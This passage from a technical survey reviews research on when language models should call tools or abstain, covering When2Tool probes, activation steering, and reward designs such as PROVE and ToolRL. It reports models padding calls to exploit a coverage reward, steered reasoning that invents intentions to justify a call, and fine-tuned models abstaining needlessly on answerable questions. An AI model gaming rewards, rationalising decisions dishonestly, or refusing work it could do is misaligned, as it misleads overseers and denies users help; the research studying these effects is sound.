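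Ravikumar offers an argument rather than a new experiment. The reward cannot be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues used the same reward with and without reasoning and found very different increases. However, the training tasks in both cases always included the necessary tools, so training gave neither model an incentive to learn to decline.

When the training data do include such cases, reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination even in a model that reasons. Ordinary GRPO on When2Call lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's hallucination rate from 41.5% to 5.7%. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that invented tool calls fell from about 8% to less than 1% after GRPO. *ToolRLA* also listed the valid tools at every step, had the harness return an error for unknown names, and added examples of recovering from these errors to the supervised data. It measured only the combined effect, so how much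 GRPO contributed is unknown.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested the idea on questions without tools. Reasoning models typically noticed missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but then continued and often guessed. The researchers trained four small models on a mixture in which about 60% of questions were unanswerable, with this reward:

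reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correctness − 0.5 × (n − k) ÷ n

Here *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions the missing information. A model that first mentions it in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then correctly abstains earns 0.63. If it stops at sentence 12 instead, it earns 0.92.

Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A simpler reward that scored only correctness, including correct abstentions, improved abstention with a similar loss of accuracy. The extra term mainly shortened the reasoning, so most of the improvement in abstention probably came from including unanswerable questions and rewarding the model for abstaining on them.

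The length of the reasoning also matters. In Qi's experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, described earlier, the rate of invented functions was lowest after 64 tokens of reasoning (0.5%) and highest after 512 (20.0%). A study that only compares reasoning with no reasoning can miss this pattern.

Training a model to abstain can still make it abstain too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test that combines retrieved documents with a model's own knowledge, evaluates a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain. Fine-tuning raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it then attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered. The untuned version had answered 43.2% of the skipped questions correctly, so many of these abstentions were unnecessary.

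## Whether a model knows it needs a tool, in When2Tool and related experiments

When2Call can't measure overcalling because none of its questions should be answered directly. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that always offers a suitable tool and measures whether the model uses it only when necessary.

### Easy and hard versions of the same task

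When2Tool has 18 environments, each with its own tools and tasks. In three of them, the model must complete a chain of three steps, each of which uses the previous result. Sun and colleagues distinguish three reasons for needing a tool, and wrote easy, medium and hard tasks for each:

| Reason | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| The computation is too large | 20 + 20 | Multiply an 11-digit number by a 12-digit one |
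| The model lacks a fact | The capital of France | The "coolant class" of an invented task force |
| The procedure is too long | The output of print(2+3) | The output of a loop that runs 111 times |

The facts in the hard tasks are fictional, so no model can have learned them in training. Every answer is an exact number, word or list, so a program can grade it.

The difficulty levels only roughly indicate whether a model needs a tool. Without tools, six models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, solved 37.0% of the easy tasks, which means many of its tool calls on those tasks were justified.

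### Prompts that discourage calls

With a neutral prompt, each model made about 2,100 to 4,400 calls on the 2,250 test tasks, excluding the three-step chains. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, nearly two per task, although it could solve about three-quarters of easy tasks without a tool.

Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" had little effect. Qwen3-14B, for example, went from 2,211 calls to 2,175. A prompt that described tools as expensive and asked the models to use them sparingly saved more calls, but at a price in accuracy. Sun and colleagues divide the accuracy lost by the number of calls saved per task. The averages for the six models were:

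| Difficulty | Accuracy lost (points) | Calls saved per task | Points lost per call saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6.3 | 0.55 | 11.3 |
| Medium | 7.9 | 0.47 | 16.9 |
| Hard | 11.1 | 0.35 | 31.5 |

The models cut more calls on easy tasks than on hard ones. But they also cut many necessary calls, and each call cut on a hard task lowered accuracy almost three times as much as one cut on an easy task. The Llama models were an exception. Llama-3.3-70B made 22% fewer calls with this prompt, and its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.2%.

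Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Combining this instruction with the prompt to use tools sparingly reduced Qwen3-14B's loss on easy tasks from 14.9 to 6.6 points per call saved, but the loss on hard tasks was still 34.7 points.

When the Llama models reasoned first, they wrote that they intended to call a tool but almost never produced a valid call. With the otherwise neutral prompt, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B, which made no valid calls. Because the models failed to write calls in the right format, these results are weak evidence about how well they judged their need for a tool.

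### Predicting need from the hidden state

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The hidden states at the last token of the prompt exist before the model has written any of its reply. Sun and colleagues tested whether these numbers could predict the need for a tool:

1. They ran each task without tools. If the model failed, they labelled the task as needing a tool. The same task could therefore have different labels for different models.
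2. They recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, from every layer.
3. Using 900 training tasks, they fitted a linear classifier, known as a probe, to predict the label from the hidden states.
4. They tested the probe on the 2,250 test tasks.

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden states *h* by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

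probability that the task needs a tool = σ(w · h + b)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the function used earlier to turn any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe is too simple to work out the answer to a task itself, so it can only pick up information already present in the hidden states in a fairly direct form.

The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two tasks that need a tool, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two tasks that don't need one. The task that needs a tool has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC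 is 0.75.

AUROC measures how well the probes rank tasks, while their accuracy, the share of correct predictions, was between 85% and 89%. This accuracy is less impressive for some models than for others. Qwen3-1.7B failed about 77% of all When2Tool tasks without tools, so always predicting that a tool is needed would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 85% for that model's probe.

### Starting the reply with a steering sentence

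Sun and colleagues' method, Probe&Prefill, uses the probe to influence the model's decision. If the probe's estimated probability that the task needs a tool is below a chosen threshold, the harness starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continues the reply and can still act against that sentence. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds less than a millisecond per task.

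With a threshold of 0.5, the models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. Raising the threshold saves more calls, as the results for Qwen3-4B show:

| Setting | Accuracy | Calls on 2,250 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, no steering | 89.2% | 2,118 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 90.4% | 1,707 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 88.5% | 1,309 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 84.8% | 1,026 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 74.7% | 657 |

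The average loss was 1.7 points, but results varied widely between models. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The gain probably had little to do with the probe. Changing the threshold changes which tasks get which sentence, yet Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The model apparently benefited from having its reply started for it, whichever sentence the probe chose.

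Sun and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen3-4B on direct answers to tasks it could solve alone and on tool calls for the rest. Accuracy rose to 91.3%, but the number of calls did not fall, and increasing the training set from 900 to 6,000 examples did not help. They did not try penalising excess calls during training.

The researchers also tried the method with Qwen3-4B on six sets of factual questions, giving the model a search tool. They trained a new probe for each set and reported the best threshold for each. Searches fell by 6% to 56%. On HotpotQA, they fell from 802 to 404 and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. However, a prompt that made tool use mandatory cut searches to 367 with no loss of accuracy, presumably because the model searched once and then stopped. Some of the savings therefore came from avoiding repeated searches, which does not require judging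 whether the first search was necessary.

### What "the model knows" can mean

Sun and colleagues' probe supports the claim that a classifier trained on a model's past failures can predict new ones from the model's hidden states. They go further and conclude that models already know when they need tools but fail to act on that knowledge. However, the model never had the labels used to train the classifier, and nothing in the experiment shows that it uses the same information when it decides whether to call a tool.

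The information may also concern the task more than the model's own abilities. A probe that only detected very long numbers would do well on When2Tool's arithmetic. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, Qwen3-4B scored 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with the original. The model's own failures therefore added some useful information, but the researchers acknowledge they have not ruled out surface cues. Without retraining, the original probe had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80 on the six sets of factual questions.

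The model's own answers also give some indication of whether it needs a tool. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability it gave to "No" in place of the probe's output. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 90.4% for the probe.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used a stricter definition of need. They ran each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. They then compared need with what the model did when it had a calculator or a search tool. The table gives needless and missed calls as a share of all questions:

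| Model | Arithmetic: needless | Arithmetic: missed | Factual: needless | Factual: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Models don't always overcall tools. Qwen3-8B used the calculator too often but searched too little, and the Llama models skipped needed calls more often than they made unnecessary ones. Skipping a call would sometimes have done no harm, because a model counts as needing the tool even if it answers correctly without it nine times out of ten.

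Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. The need probe worked better on arithmetic, where longer expressions are usually harder, than on factual questions, whose wording gives little clue to their difficulty. When the need probe and the model's action disagreed, the probe was usually right, and they describe this as a gap between knowing and doing. But they treat the probe's output as the model's own belief, even though they trained the probe on the correct labels, which makes the "knowing" look more accurate than we could expect the model's decisions to be.

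The two probes also relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden state when the model generates its first word. If the model's decision simply followed its estimate of need, the directions should have been similar. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

Using the need probe to force or block tool calls cut Llama-3.1-8B's mismatches on arithmetic from 37.8% to 14.8%. Qwen3-8B's fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, but that model needed a tool for only 14.5% of the arithmetic problems, so blocking every call would have reduced its mismatches to about 14.5% without a probe.

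### Decisions that form before the reasoning

A probe can also predict whether a model will call a tool, regardless of whether it should. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on questions from When2Call and the Berkeley leaderboard. Before either model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict its decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test. This early prediction matched the one from the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

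A prediction could succeed just because the prompt makes the right choice obvious, so the researchers also altered the model's hidden states. They took the average hidden state before tool calls and subtracted the average before replies without calls. Adding this difference to the hidden states as the model ran made it more likely to call a tool, and subtracting it made it less likely. At the strongest setting, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none.

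The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. With the intervention, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified such changes. They agreed on 58 When2Call questions where Qwen3-4B had switched to a call, and found invented facts or intentions in the reasoning for 53 of them.

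This may help explain why telling models to reason first was of limited use in When2Tool. If a model already leans strongly towards a call, its reasoning may justify the call instead of testing whether it is necessary. But the early signal did not determine every decision, and many decisions stayed the same despite the intervention. The intervention is also artificial, so it may produce more rationalisation than occurs in normal use.

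### Need, utility and affordability

Even a perfect estimate of need would not settle whether to call, because a tool can fail to help. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate three questions. (This is a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues whose title begins the same way.)

- Need: is the model's score without the tool below an acceptable level?
- Utility: how much does the tool change the score? This is the score with the tool minus the score without it, and it can be negative.
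- Affordability: is the gain worth the cost? With a budget for *K* calls, the best choice is the *K* questions with the largest positive gains.

A model's need for a tool limits the tool's utility. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a model scores 0.9 without a tool, the tool can add at most 0.1.

In one of their tests, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other entities from real chat logs. The score was the share of claims in the paragraph that a language model with web access judged to be correct. GPT-5.5 had these results:

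| Policy | Score | Questions with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.85 | 0% |
| Always search | 0.86 | 100% |
| Model decides | 0.85 | 32% |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.94 | 39% |

The first, second and fourth rows show that searching helped on some questions and hurt on others. Searching only where it helped would have raised the score by 0.09, but searching on every question raised it by just 0.01, so the harmful searches must have lowered it by about 0.08. When GPT-5.5 made its own decisions, it searched on almost as many questions as the hindsight policy but gained nothing overall, so it often searched on the wrong ones.

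Searching lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on one task, which was to write about "Sky Blue". Without a tool, the model described the colour and scored 1. When it searched, the results were mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. It then wrote about football clubs and scored 0.58.

Whether searching helps depends on the model. On 314 questions adapted from the Berkeley leaderboard's web search tasks, always searching raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.38 to 0.76 but lowered GPT-5.5's from 0.65 to 0.57. Some models searched too little. Mistral Small 3.1 did not search for any of the 500 entities and scored 0.70; always searching would have raised its score to 0.83.

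The hindsight score is an upper bound because it comes from seeing both answers to each question and keeping the better one. A real model has to decide before it knows what the search will return. Luck also raises the hindsight score. Suppose a tool has no effect, and each answer independently has an equal chance of scoring 0.8 or 0.9. Answers average 0.85 with or without the tool, but the better of two averages 0.875. GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so part of its gap between 0.85 and 0.94 may come from luck, and better decisions couldn't close that part.

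Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of six open models to predict need and positive utility. Need was easier to predict than utility in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and web search task. For GPT-OSS-120B on the entity task, the AUROC was 0.78 for need and 0.69 for utility. Need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. Giving the classifier a description of the tool did not reliably help, since one can't tell from a description of a search engine that "Sky Blue" will return football clubs.

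Most models also handled budgets poorly, often exceeding the limit even when the prompt stated the price of a call and the number of calls remaining. Allocating calls by a classifier's prediction of need usually gave better results. With a budget for 40% of the entities, it raised the score of Qwen3-30B-IT from 0.74 to 0.78. The comparison favored the classifier, which could rank all the questions before allocating any calls, while the model's own calls were accepted in order until the budget ran out.

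### Searching for answers that do not exist

Searching cannot answer some questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, January 2026) defines over-searching as continuing to search after it has stopped improving the result. Half of the paper's 1,188 test questions are unanswerable because they concern the unknown, rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" does not specify whether Georgia is the country or the US state.

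Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average.

The cost was more consistent. Xie and colleagues measure it with this formula:

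tokens per correct response = (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) ÷ correct responses

Correct abstentions count as correct responses, and the constants reflect typical prices. Search doubled the average from 382 to 765. As the researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after a limit of about seven, but the cost kept rising and abstention kept getting worse.

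How often models abstained on unanswerable questions depended heavily on what the search returned. They abstained 16% to 20% of the time when the retrieved documents only suggested an answer, and at least 89% of the time when the documents only indicated that the question had no answer. Documents of the second kind made up 13% to 22% of the results, since people rarely write pages about things that nobody knows.

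Adding ten artificial documents of this kind per question to the search collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine ranked them low. Putting examples of good abstentions in the prompt raised abstention more, from an average of 50.2% to 63.4% across the six models tested, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%.

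## Reinforcement learning on multi-step tool use in PROVE

A model can learn to make unnecessary tool calls if the reward counts only the right ones. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained four small models with a reward designed to prevent this. Their method, PROVE, comes from IBM Research and applies GRPO to tasks in which later calls often depend on the results of earlier ones.

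### Twenty services to practise in

The models practise on 20 services, including a bank, an email account, a file system, a shop and a smart home. The services offer 343 tools in total, and each has between 10 (payments) and 40 (the file system). Each service is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for software to offer tools to a model.

The servers run every call and keep track of its effects. After a transfer, for example, the account holds less money, and a second transfer may fail for lack of funds. Some earlier training methods instead looked up stored responses, which cannot reproduce such failures.

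PROVE makes 16 attempts at each task and compares their scores. Because calls have lasting effects, it gives each attempt its own session, and all the sessions start from the same state. Suppose the task is to send $80 from an account that holds $100. If all 16 attempts shared the account, the first transfer would succeed and 15 identical ones would fail. GRPO would then reinforce the first attempt and discourage the others, although the only difference was their order.

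### How the pipeline writes a task

The same servers help to produce the training data, in five steps:

1. A language model examines every pair of tools in a service. It decides whether one tool needs the other's output, whether one must run first for another reason, or whether neither depends on the other. The file system's 40 tools make 780 pairs. The result is a graph, from which the software takes chains of two to five tools.
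2. The software uses lookup tools to list accounts, products and other entities that exist on the server. It keeps only useful ones, such as accounts with money in them. Without this step, a request might mention an invented account number, and every call about it would fail.
3. A model writes a request about these entities, and a teacher model, Gemma-4-31B, responds with calls that the server runs. If a call fails, the teacher may correct the arguments, try another tool or explain the problem. Conversations last two or three turns. About 60% of requests are complete, 20% lack a required detail and 20% give minimal information.
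4. The software makes some tasks harder. In 40% of cases it adds three to eight distractor tools from other services, and in 30% it removes the lists of permitted values from the schemas. It also hides necessary tools from some conversations, so that the right response is to ask for clarification or make no call.
5. The software replays each conversation on a freshly reset server and discards it if more than 30% of the calls cause errors. It also removes near-duplicates, and checks that any password or access token came from the user or an earlier tool result.

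Replaying a conversation detects calls that fail to run, but it would miss a call that runs and does the wrong thing, such as a transfer to the wrong colleague. No person or model judge reviews the conversations. This saves labor and compute, but the reward later uses the teacher's calls as the correct answer, including any mistakes that replay missed.

The finished set has 13,517 examples:

| Type of example | Number | Share |
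|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn conversations in the 20 services | 10,895 | 80.6% |
| Conversations with a hidden tool that call for clarification | 1,500 | 11.1% |
| When2Call questions for which no call is right | 806 | 6.0% |
| Requests from another dataset that no available tool fits | 316 | 2.3% |

The last two rows total 1,122 examples, and the correct output for each contains no tool call. Training lasted 350 steps with a batch size of 16. If each batch held 16 tasks, each model trained on 5,600 tasks, fewer than half of the set.

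### The parts of the reward

For tasks that require calls, PROVE adds five scores:

reward = 0.5 × validity + 0.5 × coverage + 0.15 × efficiency + 0.2 × tool names + 0.1 × argument values

Validity measures whether the calls work. Each call gets a third of a point for naming a tool that exists, a third for including all required arguments with the right types, and a third for running without an error. The validity score is the average over all the model's calls. For example, a transfer call that omits the amount scores 0.33, and one with valid arguments that fails for lack of funds scores 0.67.

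Coverage measures how many of the reference calls the model made, in a workable order:

coverage = (1 ÷ |G|) × the sum, over all reference calls g, of m(g) × o(g)

Here |G| is the number of reference calls. The term m(g) is 1 if the model called the same tool with all the same argument names, and 0 otherwise. The term o(g) is 1 if that call came after every call that g depends on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference calls look up a colleague's account number and then send money to it. If the model makes the two calls in reverse order, the lookup counts and the transfer does not, so coverage is 0.5.

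The tool-name score is the share of the model's calls that use a tool found anywhere in the reference:

tool names = calls to tools in the reference ÷ all calls

Abdelaziz and colleagues added it because, in early runs, models learned to write valid calls well before they reliably chose the right tools.

Coverage ignores the values of arguments, so a separate score compares them. For each matched pair of calls, it takes the share of values that agree with the reference, then averages over the pairs:

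argument values = (1 ÷ |M|) × the sum, over all matched pairs, of (values that agree ÷ arguments in the reference call)

|M| is the number of matched pairs. If a transfer has three arguments and the model sends $800 where the user asked for $80, this score is 0.67. The total falls by only 0.033 out of a maximum of 1.3, provided the account holds enough money for the transfer to go through.

The efficiency score penalises excess calls and is never positive. The five scores do not apply to the 1,122 examples that require no call. For those, the reward is 1 if the model makes no call and 0 if it makes any. The text of the reply does not count, as in the Berkeley irrelevance test.

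### Why coverage alone encourages extra calls

Coverage divides the number of matched calls by the number of reference calls, not by the number of calls the model made, so an extra call can raise coverage if it matches but doesn't lower it otherwise. A model that is unsure which of three tools is right therefore gets the highest expected coverage by calling all three.

PROVE counters this with a budget that grows with the task:

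budget = n + (0.5 × n, rounded up)

efficiency = −0.5 × (calls above the budget ÷ budget)

Here *n* is the number of calls in the reference. A task that needs four calls has a budget of 4 + 2 = 6, so two additional lookups carry no penalty. Nine calls exceed the budget by three, which gives an efficiency score of −0.5 × 3 ÷ 6 = −0.25. After weighting, this lowers the reward by 0.0375.

That is less than a third of the 0.125 the model loses in coverage for missing one of the four steps. The tool-name score can have a larger effect. If five of the nine calls go to tools outside the reference, that score falls from 1 to 0.44, which subtracts another 0.11. The table compares four invented attempts. It assumes that every call runs, that all matched calls have the right values, and that no other step depends on the missed one.

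| Attempt | Coverage alone | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct calls | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Four correct calls and five more to the same tools | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Four correct calls and five more to other tools | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Three correct calls and one to another tool | 0.75 | 1.13 |

If the reward is coverage alone, the first three attempts tie, so training does not favor the short one. The full reward ranks the short one first, but it still ranks both nine-call attempts above the short attempt that missed a step, so a model can still explore when that helps.

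Even the small penalty matters when attempts are otherwise equal. If a group contained only the first two attempts in the table, their advantages would be +1 and −1, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group.

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), models could crop and enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. A small bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made the models call it much more often, both on questions they failed without it and on questions they could already answer. *MATCH* (2026) cites a training method, OTC-PO, that discourages unnecessary calls by adding a penalty for inefficient calling.

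### Results for four models

Abdelaziz and colleagues tested each model before and after training on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, on the customer service tasks of τ²-bench, and on T-Eval, which scores six skills such as planning and reviewing results. Their summary table lists only the scores after training, next to the gains. The starting scores come from their detailed results:

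| Model | Berkeley multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 → 29.0 | 25.0 → 28.6 | 76.7 → 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 → 26.9 | 25.8 → 29.3 | 78.8 → 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 → 16.8 | 15.0 → 21.8 | 66.9 → 73.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 → 33.5 | 24.9 → 31.3 | 73.5 → 77.9 |

All 12 scores rose, but two of the four gains on the Berkeley tasks were close to zero. Out of 800 conversations, Qwen3-8B succeeded in about seven more and Granite in about one more. Changes that small could come from the run-to-run variation described earlier.

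Granite's average score stayed flat because a 6.5-point gain on the missing-function set, whose tasks withhold a function, offset drops of 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of the other three sets. Qwen3-4B also gained most on the missing-function set, by 15 points. PROVE's training data include conversations with hidden tools, so the training could plausibly have caused these gains.

Qwen3-8B's results are harder to interpret. Higher learning rates made its training unstable, so the researchers used one-twentieth of Qwen3-4B's rate. All five parts of its reward stayed almost flat during training, yet its τ²-bench score rose by 3.5 points. The paper gives no margins of error, and some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

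The other three models made fewer excess calls on the training tasks as training progressed, as shown by their efficiency penalty shrinking towards zero. The Berkeley scores cannot show whether they also made fewer excess calls on new tasks, because the leaderboard does not penalise extra calls.

PROVE beat supervised fine-tuning on the same data in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on the Berkeley tasks, where supervised fine-tuning reached 22.5% and PROVE 16.8%. On τ²-bench, supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores of three of the four models. Qwen3-8B fell from 25.8% to 11.5%, so imitating the teacher's conversations damaged skills the model already had.

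### Removing parts of the reward

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with one part changed at a time. The table gives the difference from the full reward in percentage points:

| Change | Berkeley multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validity score | −5.2 | +2.1 | −3.4 |
| No coverage score | −2.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| No efficiency penalty | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
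| No tool-name score | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| No argument-value score | +1.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Penalty kept, but no spare calls in the budget | −6.6 | −3.1 | +0.4 |

The last row sets the budget equal to the number of reference calls, so a task that needs four calls has a budget of four. This strict penalty did more harm than removing the penalty, with differences that add up to −9.3 points for the strict version and −5.7 for no penalty. The paper mistakenly attributes the strict version's drop of about nine points to removing the penalty. A strict budget may discourage lookups that a task needs.

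Another test casts doubt on how much these differences mean. When the researchers regenerated the training data with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B's Berkeley score was 22.6% instead of 29.0%. They describe the results with the two teachers as within noise. If a 6.4-point gap is noise, nearly every difference in the table could be too; otherwise, the method depends on the choice of teacher. Qwen3-8B's score hardly changed with the new teacher, but training had hardly changed that model to begin with.

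Qwen3-4B still scored at least 22.4% on the Berkeley tasks in every version, up from 18.8% before training. The evidence that training helped this model is therefore stronger than the evidence that any one part of the reward did. None of the experiments replaced the live servers with stored responses, so the benefit of live execution is also unproven.

### ToolRL and training one step at a time

ToolRL (Qian et al., 2025), the method with graded scores described earlier, uses 4,000 examples from three existing datasets instead of live servers. One dataset gives tools and parameters random names so that the model has to read the descriptions.

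ToolRL splits each multi-step task into separate steps. For the third call, for example, the model receives a correct record of the first two, and the reward compares its next call with the reference. Scoring this way takes little compute, but the model never has to recover from its own earlier mistake. In PROVE, the model works through the whole task and sees the consequences of its calls.

ToolRL's reward also discourages some extra calls. Its tool-name score is the number of distinct tool names that appear in both the model's calls and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either. If a step needs one call with two arguments, the correct call earns a total reward of 4, and adding a call to a second tool lowers the total to 3.25. Writing the correct call twice still earns 4, because the set of names does not change.

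ToolRL training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the Berkeley multi-turn tasks from 4.3% to 18.1%. With PROVE, the same model rose from 13.1% to 16.8%. Because the starting scores are so different, the two groups' test settings evidently differed, and the results do not show which method is better. ToolRL's three smaller models all stayed below 4% on these tasks.

The effect of training on unnecessary calls varied by model. When no tool fitted the request, Qwen2.5-3B correctly made no call in 56.0% of cases before training and 84.8% after. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 82.5% to 56.4%, though its high starting score may only reflect how rarely it wrote a usable call.

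Adding a reward for longer reasoning made the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, much worse at deciding whether to call a tool. It refrained in only 4.5% of the cases where no tool fitted. Qwen2.5-3B's rate fell to 71.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B's barely changed.

### Tool training at laboratory scale

PROVE's 343 tools are few by the standards of large developers. For Kimi K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, according to its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Moonshot then created thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and selection of tools, and wrote tasks for them, each with a rubric listing the criteria for success.

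Language models simulated the users, and a simulator stood in for the tools. A model judge compared each trajectory with the rubric and discarded those that failed. The resulting tens of thousands of examples went into supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 has since replaced K2, with the far larger collection of sandboxes mentioned earlier.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an automated process that produced 1,827 environments and 4,417 synthetic tasks for reinforcement learning. A model gathers data on a subject, writes tools for using the data, and proposes a task with a solution and a checking program. It then makes the task progressively harder. DeepSeek-AI kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

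One of these tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes many lookups, but a program can check a finished plan easily.

The program checks only the outcome, so it accepts any valid plan, whichever calls led to it. PROVE's coverage score compares the model's calls with one reference, so an equally good solution that uses different tools loses points. However, checking only the outcome does not limit the number of calls. DeepSeek-V3.2 often checked its work redundantly, and some trajectories exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, even though training included a penalty for length.

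DeepSeek-AI also tested whether training on synthetic tasks carries over to other tools. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone improved scores on τ²-bench and two tests with MCP tools. Training only on search and coding tasks did not improve those scores, although DeepSeek-AI had far more of these tasks (50,275 for search and 24,667 for coding).

The approaches compare as follows:

| Training data | Tools or environments | Tasks or examples | Main check |
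|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL | Tools from three datasets | 4,000 | Match with reference calls |
| PROVE | 343 tools on 20 servers | 13,517 | Live execution and match with reference calls |
| Kimi K2, synthetic tool use | More than 23,000 tools | Tens of thousands | Model judge with a rubric |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, general tasks | 1,827 environments | 4,417 | A program for each task |

In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues trained 849 models at Apple on different mixtures drawn from 458,752 synthetic tasks. As the amount of data grew, adding more varied tools and databases helped more than adding tasks. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training across more than 10,000 environments, far more than DeepSeek-V3.2 used.

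In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI describes training separate specialist models with GRPO in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. A single model then learns to match the output probabilities of more than ten of these specialists on text it generates itself. The supporting software runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. DeepSeek-V4 also has a special marker that makes the model explicitly decide whether a prompt needs a web search or a direct answer.

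### Simulated tools and model judges

Simulated tools let developers train models to use services that are private, or that would be expensive or dangerous to call during training. They can also produce failures on demand. Moonshot's simulator tracks the state after each call and deliberately varies the outcome, including some partial failures and unusual cases.

A model trained with simulated tools may learn how the simulator behaves rather than how the real tool does. *GTM* (2025) describes a language model trained to imitate tools. This model could replace a real search service in training but could not fully replace a document retrieval system, which resembled few of the real tools GTM's developers had collected. Moonshot acknowledges the limits of simulation and uses real sandboxes for coding, where a model's program passes or fails tests.

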